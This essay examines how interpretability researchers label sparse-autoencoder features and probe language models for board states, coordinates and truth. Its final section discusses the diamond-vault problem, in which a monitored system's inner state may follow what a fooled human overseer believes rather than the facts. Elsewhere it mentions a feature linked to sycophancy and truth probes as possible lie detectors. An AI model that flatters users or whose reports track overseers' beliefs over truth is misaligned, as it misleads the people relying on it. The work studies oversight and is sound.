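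## How researchers label features, and what their choices decide

A researcher has to pick out a direction in the model's activations and call it "Paris" before anyone can ask whether the Paris feature is about the city or about the use of a word. Feser would expect interests to enter at this stage, because people choose both the direction and the name.

### From activations to a label

The usual procedure has five steps:

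1. Researchers choose a layer of the model and train a sparse autoencoder on its activation vectors.
2. They run a large collection of text through the model and record the passages on which each feature is most active.
3. A person, or more often another language model, reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.
4. A language model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The correlation between the predicted and the actual activity is the description's score.
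5. Researchers raise or lower the feature's activity and see whether the output changes as the description would lead them to expect.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that the description comes entirely from what activates the feature, so it ignores what the feature does to the output. Step 5 is meant to make up for this, but it takes more work. One Anthropic study they discuss analysed only 29 features this way.

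Most of these steps rely on a theory of content, though researchers seldom mention one. Step 1 doesn't, because the autoencoder is trained to copy vectors using few features, whatever those features stand for. The labels in steps 2 and 3 depend on what is most probably present when the feature is active. Roche and Sober showed that this rule can never favour *dog* over *dog or fox*, and for the same reason it can't favour "the Golden Gate Bridge" over "a bridge". Step 4 helps because it also measures how likely the feature is to be active when the description fits.

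Suppose a collection has 100 passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, 1,000 about other bridges and many about other things. A feature is active on 90 of the Golden Gate Bridge passages, 10 of the passages about other bridges and none of the rest. A second collection is the same but leaves out the 990 passages about other bridges on which the feature was inactive.

| Collection | Label | Active passages that fit the label | Fitting passages on which the feature is active |
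|---|---|---|---|
| First | The Golden Gate Bridge | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| First | A bridge | 100 of 100 | 100 of 1,100 |
| Second | The Golden Gate Bridge | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Second | A bridge | 100 of 100 | 100 of 110 |

The narrow label has the higher correlation in the first collection, and the broad label does in the second. The model is the same in both cases, so the best-scoring label depends partly on the choice of texts.

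Neither collection helps researchers decide whether the feature represents the bridge or text about the bridge. This is the distality problem again, and Roche and Sober found that correlation doesn't solve it.

In step 5, researchers look instead at how the model uses the feature. If we think of the model's later layers as the feature's consumer, steering shows what that consumer does with it now. But on Millikan's theory, content depends on what the consumer did in the past that explains why the consumer is there.

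It may be hard to work out even what a component does now. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from songbirds. When researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing suffers at once, but when they destroy the region, the singing recovers. The brief silencing had apparently disrupted other regions as well. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers switch off a component. So an intervention may show that a component makes a difference without showing what its job is.

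### Information, use and the possibility of error

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds two kinds of principle in most theories of content. Under *information* principles, a state represents X if it correlates with X under the relevant conditions, such as those of evolution or training. Under *use* principles, roughly, a state represents X if it leads to further processing and behaviour directed at X. Researchers have evidence that a unit represents cats by the first kind of principle if it is active when the input concerns cats, and by the second if raising its activity makes the model talk about cats.

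Chalmers doubts that either information or use alone is enough to determine what a state represents. He thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use often leaves the answer indeterminate.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, had already turned similar ideas into tests. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject, if three conditions hold:

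- The activations carry information about the property.
- The system uses this information to perform its task.
- The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

To test the first condition, researchers train a *probe*, which is a simple classifier that tries to read the property off the activations. Harding measures the information as

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is our uncertainty about the property before we look at the activations $h$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains afterwards. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, we start with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the activations reduce it to 0.2 bits, they carry 0.8 bits of information. A good probe shows that they carry at least a certain amount, since a better probe might find more.

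As Goldstein and Levinstein note, a weaker notion of information than Dretske's can leave room for error, and this is one.

Harding proposes testing the second condition by removing the information about the property, leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the system then does worse at its task. Because the later layers might extract the property differently from a given probe, she requires the change to make the property less certain for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. She says it is an open problem which probes are plausible stand-ins.

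The third condition is meant to explain failures. In an example Harding imagines, a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This suggestion makes sense only if the model has a state that can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

Other writers leave this condition out. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves, so a test for representation needn't mention error. Chalmers thinks a good theory of content should allow for the possibility of error, but that this possibility doesn't help determine content. He seems right that knowing a state can be wrong doesn't tell us what it is about. But asking what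 an error would look like can help us choose between two labels, as the coffin case below shows.

Harding's account also lets the researcher choose the task. This allows Harding to set aside whether language models have content of their own, but *Representation in large language models* objects that a general account of representation shouldn't be relative to a task. If a state represents number relative to one task and nothing relative to another, Feser could say that the researcher who picks the task helps decide what the state represents. Harding could reply that whether the information helps with a given task is a fact that doesn't depend on who asks. That is true, but if no task is the model's own, what the state represents still depends on somebody's choice of task. Philosophers who look to training for functions are trying to find a task that belongs to the model.

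### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known label comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had already released. According to Chalmers, the largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting.

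One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that pictures of the bridge activated it too. It also responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, so it can't have been about just one English phrase. Steering with the feature made Claude talk about the bridge, so there was evidence both that the feature carried information about the bridge and that Claude used it.

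The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* welcomes the work but objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature". Labellers look at the passages on which a feature is most active, but the post claims that most of the time when this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. One participant in the discussion of the post suggests ignoring any activity below about half of the maximum. Another thinks that this would leave out what the feature contributes when it is weakly active.

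Chalmers mentions that other bridges can activate the feature, which leaves open whether the model has made a mistake or the label is too narrow. If the activity is weak, a cut-off at half the maximum excludes these cases but doesn't answer the question, since later layers may still use the weak activity. Steering doesn't answer it either, because, as Grindrod observes, researchers usually have to push a feature beyond any level it would normally reach to get noticeable results.

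A feature can also pass both tests without being about what its label mentions. Anthropic's researchers found a feature that was active when Claude was sycophantic. As Chalmers remarks, people can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. Raising the activity of such a feature might make a model flatter its users, much as alcohol makes people talkative without being about talking. The bridge feature is a better candidate for a representation because we can at least say what it might be about.

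### Coffee and coffins

Ronge and colleagues tried the same methods on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used ready-made autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers, and another language model had written the labels. They reproduced the basic result. A feature in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Given "My favorite drink is", the model normally wrote about margaritas and mojitos. With the feature turned up, it wrote about drinking coffee, usually black.

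Ronge and colleagues tested a feature in layer 29 that was labelled "references to coffee" but was also active on the word "coffin". They gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, which it normally completed with "coffin". When they turned the feature well down, the model avoided that word and used related ones such as "casket". They suggest that the feature stands for the letters "coff" and not for coffee.

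When a coffee feature is active on coffins, either the model has misrepresented something or the researcher has used the wrong label. Harding says that a misrepresentation normally makes the rest of the system treat the input as having a property it lacks. If the model had mistaken coffins for coffee, we might expect it to mention beans or cups when writing about the funeral. Instead it used "coffin" correctly, and turning the feature down removed the word without changing the subject. This suggests that the label was wrong, but the evidence comes from only one sentence and doesn't show whether the feature represents a string of letters or just helps the model produce one.

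Other labels failed in similar ways. A feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was also active on "exposure" in the photographic sense, and turning it down made the model avoid the word in that context too. A feature labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison". A feature labelled as being about climate change was active on over 96% of tokens.

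Even a sensible label may not distinguish a feature from similar features. Layer 18 had five coffee features, including one for cafés and coffee culture and one for coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label and measured how active all five features were on each list. The intended feature was the most active on only two of the five lists.

Steering could also be unreliable. A slight increase in a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and a larger increase changed it to tennis. A feature for the effects of coffee on health led the model to coffee at one strength and to hot tea at a slightly higher one.

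The researchers acknowledge that these examples are selected, so the examples show that a label can be wrong but not how many labels are. Whoever uses the label "coffee" presumably wants the feature to be about coffee, but wanting this didn't prevent the feature from being active on coffins.

### Texts that a feature misses

Researchers who look only at the texts that activate a feature most strongly can't see which similar texts fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it and asked a language model to write 10 more like them. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it.

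The researchers sampled 10,000 features from an autoencoder with about a million, trained on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. They excluded rare features and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061. Most had high sensitivity. For 1,347 features, a description predicted the feature's activity with a score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

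So about 6% of the features that looked easy to interpret failed to activate on at least half of the new texts. To check whether those texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 of the texts that had failed with some that had activated a feature and some written for a different feature, and asked people to judge them without knowing which was which. People rated 79% of the failed texts and 83% of the successful ones indistinguishable from the original examples, so the imitations seem to have been good. But the 6% figure may not hold for features in general, because the selection left out almost four fifths of the sample.

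A feature that is inactive on half of the texts about melons might be about something narrower than melons that people haven't noticed. But the gap may also come from the autoencoder. Tian and colleagues describe earlier work on *feature absorption*, in which a general feature such as "math" is inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. Leaving "math" out reduces the autoencoder's penalty for using many features. The original model may still represent algebra as mathematics, so we can't conclude from the inactive feature that it doesn't.

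Average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders. Researchers choose the number of features in advance, so their choice affects how reliably the features activate for what they seem to stand for.

### Different features from the same model

Two autoencoders trained on the same model may not find the same features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on a small language model, Pythia-70m. Across three runs, they used the same data in the same order and changed only the random numbers that training started from. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other runs.

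The results depended heavily on $k$, the number of features the autoencoder may use for each vector. About 64% of features were stable when $k$ was 64, about 56% when it was 128, and only about 3% when it was 256. In the last case, most features were hardly ever active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. Lim and colleagues also report that Paulo and Belrose had earlier compared two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of features were the same.

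Researchers have to decide what counts as the same feature. Lim and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows two directions to be up to about 46 degrees apart. This is stricter than it sounds, because random directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly always much further apart. Matched features were also active on mostly the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90. A stricter threshold would lower the percentages of features counted as matching but not change how far apart the directions are.

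The size of the dictionary also affects how many features researchers find for the same subject. Ronge and colleagues report that Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature with an autoencoder of 1 million features, two with 4 million, and eleven with 34 million. A larger dictionary may work like a stronger microscope, revealing features that were all there from the start. Or it may divide the same activity more finely just because it has more entries.

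Williams and colleagues question whether there has to be one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only real level. Which level matters most depends on what the researchers want to do, and Williams and colleagues think the same may be true of features. They suggest judging each division by how well it helps us understand, predict and change what the model does.

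Some evidence suggests that part of the structure doesn't depend on the training run. Hu and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others in which single features varied between autoencoders but the *subspaces* they occupied were reproducible. A flat surface is a simple example of a subspace. Two surveyors can lay different grids over the same field and still agree about the field. If features are like the lines of a grid, it may be better to ask what the whole subspace represents than what a single feature represents.

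### Are meanings built from features?

The dispute over whether features support *holism* also concerns what the basic units are. Holism is the view that a word's meaning depends at least partly on its relations to other words. Grindrod and his colleagues had argued that language models suggest this view, because a model stores words as points in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. Features seem to suggest the opposite, since perhaps the meaning of "king" is a combination of simpler parts, such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and its distance from "queen" merely follows from the parts they share.

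Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected to holism because two words may be close in one space and far apart in another, so their similarity depends on which space we choose. Grindrod and his colleagues answer that no single space fixes a word's meaning. On their view, two spaces capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. Grindrod now argues that features don't undermine this account, provided that they are countable.

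The instability of features seems to give holists another reply, though it doesn't show that holism is true. If one autoencoder finds a single San Francisco feature and another finds eleven, it is hard to believe that the meaning of "San Francisco" consists of exactly the parts that one of them found. The distances between the model's own vectors are the same whichever autoencoder we train. But the meaning could still have parts that neither autoencoder has found. Even if holism is true of words, it doesn't follow that it is true of features. We also can't tell from a network of neighbouring words which of them, if any, are about a city.

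### What depends on the researcher

We can sort what goes into a claim such as "this is a coffee feature" by what would change if the researcher had made different choices.

| What goes into the claim | What would change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layer, number of features, number active at once, random starting point | The vehicle that the researcher finds | One San Francisco feature or eleven |
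| Texts collected, cut-off for activity, model that writes the description | Only the label | "Coffee" or "coff" |
| How active a given direction is on a given text, and what the model does if someone changes that activity | Nothing, because these facts don't depend on the researcher's wishes | The "coffee" feature is active on "coffin" |

The choices in the second row show that our descriptions of features depend on our interests, but they lend little support to the charge that content itself does. A label has only derived content, so it isn't surprising that it varies with the people who give it. Egan could say that a label is the kind of gloss she has in mind, but a gloss can still fit badly, as the label "references to coffee" did.

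The first row supports the charge better. If nothing in the network makes one way of dividing it up correct, and researchers choose among the ways according to what they want to control or predict, then their interests help determine what the vehicles are, and therefore whether any state has the content *coffee*. Feser raises a similar difficulty about the near end of the causal chain when he asks why it should stop at one brain process rather than the next.

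However, not every choice in the first row expresses an interest. Nobody prefers one set of random numbers to another because of what she wants to know. A feature that disappears when the random numbers change may therefore be an accident of training the autoencoder rather than a product of anyone's interests. But a researcher may well choose the number of features to get the level of detail she needs.

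The best reply is that choosing a direction to study doesn't determine what activates it. A researcher who wanted fine detail may have found eleven San Francisco features, but she didn't decide which texts would activate them or what the model would do without them. Those facts were settled before she looked, just as Popper's naming machine behaves the same way whatever we put in our graph of it. One large feature and eleven small ones could all be real, like an organ and its cells. Dennett could agree, since he holds that several patterns can exist whether or not anyone notices them.

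This reply may cover too many facts, since a direction chosen at random would also be active to some degree on some texts, and pushing the model far enough along it would presumably change the output. To show that only some directions are vehicles, we need a further fact about the model, such as what its later layers respond to or what training favoured. The reproducible subspaces are a reason to think such a fact exists, though they may not divide into units as neat as "coffee".

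## Experiments that separate the world, the text and human belief

Suppose someone types "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" into a language model, and types it again the day after the Polish government secretly moves to Kraków. The tokens and the model's weights are the same in both runs, so every activation is the same too. Changing the world makes no difference to a single run unless it also changes the prompt. As Garg notes in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the data processing inequality implies that no internal state can carry more information about something than the input does.

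Experimenters therefore need inputs for which the facts, the wording and common opinion don't match. They can also compare models that learned from different texts, or change a model's activations directly. Most of the relevant work is about a board game, geographic locations, and true and false statements.

### Board positions from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player traps a line of her opponent's discs between two of her own, the trapped discs change colour. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that the model had about 25 million weights and learned from 20 million games in which a program chose legal moves at random. When Garg tested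 the model on 1,000 new games, its predicted move was legal in 99.94% of positions.

Li's group trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that the best ones had an error rate of only 1.7%. This is weaker evidence that the model represents the board than it sounds, because the moves determine the position, so a state that only recorded the moves would carry complete information about the board in Dretske's sense. The probes were also nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the probe, rather than the model, computed the board position.

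Li's group answered part of this worry by editing the activations so that the probe read a different board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe was enough to read the board if it classified discs as "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of as black or white.

Garg has since measured how much the choice of categories matters. The comparison is with a *floor*, which is how well one can predict a square without the model, knowing only who placed a disc there and ignoring all later changes of colour. For black and white, the floor is 80%. A linear probe reached only 74%, so its success is no evidence that the model keeps track of the changes. A nonlinear probe reached 89%, which is the following share of the possible improvement:

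$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}} = \frac{0.89 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.45$$

For "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe reached 99% against a floor of 81%, and $U$ was 0.92.

Researchers first looked for black and white in the model because those are the colours people see on a board. But if we swap all the colours and also swap whose turn it is, the legal moves stay the same. The later layers therefore need to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, whatever their colour. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. These results support theories like Millikan's, on which content depends on what the consumer of a representation needs, and they also satisfy Fodor's demand that a representation have effects on behaviour.

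The finding holds for more than one model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board and that their board features were very similar. Different sparse autoencoders often find different features in the same model, so this similarity is useful evidence that some vehicles don't depend on a particular training run.

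The program that produced the training games didn't need a board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) relies on "bridge principles" to connect the tokens with a board, including a convention that assigns each token to a square. The games don't fully determine that convention. If we turn the board through 180 degrees, the opening position looks the same, and F5 lands where C4 was. Every legal game then becomes another legal game, which random play is equally likely to produce. So nothing in the training text favours reading "F5" as the square F5 rather than the square C4. Putnam similarly pairs each thing with a partner and reinterprets every word at once. The experiments show that the model has a structure which matches the board, but people decide which square each token stands for.

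### Coordinates from place names

Real places are a better test because they exist whether or not anyone writes about them. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the models' activations. The probes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world. Gurnee and Tegmark took this and similar results for dates as evidence that the models had learned something about the real world and not just superficial statistics.

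But a place's name is itself a clue to where it is. Garg found that the spelling of the names alone accounted for 61% of the variation. For places within New York City, whose names often include a borough or a street number, spelling accounted for 33%, about as much as the probe on the largest Llama-2 model (36%) and more than the probe on the smallest (22%).

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made a more demanding comparison. *Static* vectors are embeddings of words or Wikipedia articles that don't change with the prompt, so anything a probe finds in them was available from word associations. The results for 5,984 places the probes had not seen were as follows.

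| What the probe reads | Variation accounted for (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation with true latitude within a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors (GloVe) | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Static vector for the Wikipedia article | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 77% / 81% | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 89% / 90% | 758 km | 0.36 |

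Always guessing the average location for a place's country would account for about 96% of the variation in location. So a high score requires only a way to sort places by country, not a map, and texts about a place are full of hints about its country. But Llama-2's typical error is less than a third of the article vectors', even though each article vector was matched to the right place from the start and Llama-2 had to work out which place a name referred to. Barenholtz claims only that the probes don't show that language models have a map, not that they lack one.

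None of the probes could locate places on a continent that was missing from their training data. This is only limited evidence against a map, because a model could store the layout of each continent along different directions, and a probe can't learn the directions for a continent it wasn't trained on.

Barenholtz recommends testing places whose location differs from what their names and associated words would suggest. Reno, for example, is about 140 km further west than Los Angeles, although California is west of Nevada and most people would probably guess the opposite. A feature that tracks longitude should put Reno further west, and one that tracks common belief should not. A probe with a typical error of 758 km can't measure such a small difference, so researchers would need larger mismatches or much better probes. Even a clear result for Reno would distinguish the facts from common belief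 but not from the text, because many texts state the city's longitude correctly.

Word statistics can also explain why the probes work. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that simple word vectors will therefore arrange the months in a circle, as language models do. A similar argument explains why a linear probe can read off years and coordinates.

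They then removed all the statistics about two months occurring together from counts based on the English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, presumably because "may" is also a verb.) Other words carry the same information, since "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable $t$, the time of year:

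$$P(\text{word}_i \mid t) = P(\text{word}_i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr)$$

Here $t_i$ is the season that word $i$ goes with, and $g$ is largest when $t$ is close to $t_i$. How often two words occur together then depends on the gap between their seasons.

This seems to support the view that features represent co-occurrence statistics, since the statistics are enough to produce the circle. But it also shows that one variable underlies thousands of separate statistics. If a state represents the last thing that all the routes to it share, the months' circle represents the time of year rather than a long list of word counts. A novelist can write in July about Christmas, so $t$ is the season that a text is about. The season in which the writer is working is a more distant cause, and the equation doesn't distinguish between the two.

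Researchers can learn more about what a model uses by changing its activations. Williams describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues pushed the activations for city names away from what their probe associated with the right coordinates. The models then got much worse at naming the country each city was in. This helps theories that require a state to be used, though the researchers didn't test a comparable change based on word statistics. They also counted true answers as successes, although training had rewarded these models only for predicting text.

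### Truth, wording and common belief

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that true and false statements lie in different directions in Llama-2's activations. If so, a probe might detect when a model's output conflicts with what it represents as true. Garg compares the accuracy of their probes with that of a classifier given only the wording of the statements. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

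| Statements used for training | Statements used for testing | Wording alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | The same, with "not" added | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 50% | 96% | 99% |

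A probe that had learned only that "Paris" goes with "France" would classify "Paris is not in France" as true. It would get almost every negated sentence wrong, while a probe for truth would get almost every one right. The accuracy of the probes in the first row fell between the two. In the second row, a classifier could learn that a statement is true if it begins with a big number. That rule is always wrong once "smaller" replaces "larger", and the probe on the 13B model did almost as badly.

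In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported that truth probes fail on negated sentences. Barenholtz cites their work as showing that such probes fail to generalise in basic ways. The last two rows suggest a partial solution. When the training statements include both a relation and its opposite, the simple shortcuts no longer work, and the probe succeeds on a new subject where the wording doesn't help. So true statements about numbers and about translation probably do share a direction in these models.

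That direction could still represent something other than truth. Nearly everyone agrees about where Paris is and which of two numbers is larger, so the same statements are also the ones that most people believe. To separate truth from common belief, researchers need statements of all four kinds:

| | Most people believe it | Most people don't |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Paris is in France | Some surprising fact |
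| **False** | People use only ten percent of their brains | Paris is in Spain |

Common misconceptions provide examples for the lower left box, and corrections of them provide examples for the upper right. But corrections tend to have a distinctive style. If the question is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the true answer will often begin with "no", so a probe could do well by detecting denials. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) sets out instructions for rewriting the answers so that a probe that relied on denials would get them wrong. The true answer becomes a plain statement that knuckle cracking makes harmless gas bubbles in the joints, and the false one becomes "No, knuckle cracking does not typically pass without consequence to your joints."

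If a probe passed this test, that would be good evidence that the direction doesn't just represent popular opinion. But the truth about knuckles is in medical books and encyclopedias, which were probably among the training texts, so the direction could represent what well-informed sources say. To rule that out, we would need to test the probe on a truth that none of the texts contain or imply.

### When nobody has written the truth down

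Until the 1980s, most doctors thought that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, but a bacterium causes many of them. A model trained only on texts from before 1975 would presumably treat the old theory as true, and one trained on recent texts would not, although ulcers haven't changed. In the Warsaw example, the facts change but the texts don't, and the activations stay the same. So the activations vary with the texts and not with the facts.

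The activations can depend on the texts without being about them. The same test gives the same result for a doctor in 1975, whose opinion about ulcers depended on what she had read in medical journals. Her belief was false, but it was still about ulcers rather than the journals. The texts are the nearer cause of the activations, as Ann's retina is the nearer cause of her belief. If this kind of experiment could settle what a state is about, it would show that Ann's belief is about her retina.

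Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that a fine-tuned version of the older model misrepresents ulcers, while *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* implies that it correctly represents what people believed about them. Both sides would predict the same measurements of the model's activations.

Experiments can still test the factual claims that each theory relies on. For example, researchers could recruit raters who hold some known false beliefs and fine-tune two copies of a model, rewarding one for answers the raters approve of and the other for true answers. If a feature became stronger only in the second copy, this would be evidence that training had favoured it for its connection with the truth. On a theory like Shea's, the two copies could then have states with different contents.

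But no such result would show that Shea's theory is correct. Suppose a faulty disk happened to produce a file identical to Llama-2's weights. Every probe and intervention would give the same results on this accidental copy as on the original. Like Swampman, the copy would have no training history. An etiological theory therefore implies that its features represent nothing, while a theory based on present probabilities implies that they have the same content as the original's. Probes also couldn't establish whether content requires consciousness, as Searle claims, or whether our purposes determine which content we ascribe, as Egan claims.

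### The diamond and the photograph

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system receives images from a camera and learns to predict what the camera will show next. Its owners want to find an inner state that tells them whether the diamond is still there. Suppose they train a probe to do this on ordinary days and ordinary burglaries, and it is always right.

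```
diamond → light → camera image ─┬─→ system's inner state
                                └─→ what a person watching believes
```

The state could be tracking the diamond or the image, or it could match what a person watching would believe. These come apart only in unusual situations:

| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Does the image show a diamond? | Would a person watching think it is there? |
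|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary burglary | No | No | No |
| Burglar puts a good photograph in front of the lens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Burglar's photograph has a visible edge | No | Yes | No |
| Something covers the lens | Yes | No | Unsure |

The choice between the diamond and the image is the distality problem, and the owners could lose a diamond if they get it wrong. They have tested only the first two rows, where a probe would pass whichever column the state follows.

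Adding more cases may not help if the owners label them by watching the camera. When a photograph fools them, they will write "diamond present". A probe that reads the state most like their belief will then score higher than a more useful probe that reads a state tracking the diamond. Truth probes have the same weakness because people label the statements, and the probes would be most useful for statements that people can't check.

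How the owners trained the system also matters. If it only had to predict the next image, a match with the image may be enough to explain its success, and Shea's theory would then favour the image. If it also had to predict what the camera would show after the photograph fell down, a state that tracked the diamond would help, much as a state that tracks the board helps Othello-GPT. If the owners also regularly opened the vault and rewarded the system for being right about the diamond, the case for the diamond would be stronger still.

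The owners can test this by showing the system two films that end with the same image. In one, a burglar takes the diamond and puts up a photograph. In the other, nobody touches anything. If the inner state differs at the end, it isn't simply following the current image. If it is the same, the state may be about the image, or it may be about the diamond and mistaken. To tell these apart, the owners could make the theft more obvious. A state that is about the diamond should change once the evidence is clear enough, and the owners could then make it more reliable by giving the system better evidence. If the state never changes, they should look for a different one.

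They can only run this test for tricks they have thought of. If a burglar leaves no trace in any of the images, the system receives the same input it would have received if the diamond were still there. No probe could then detect the theft, so the owners would need another sensor or would have to open the vault.
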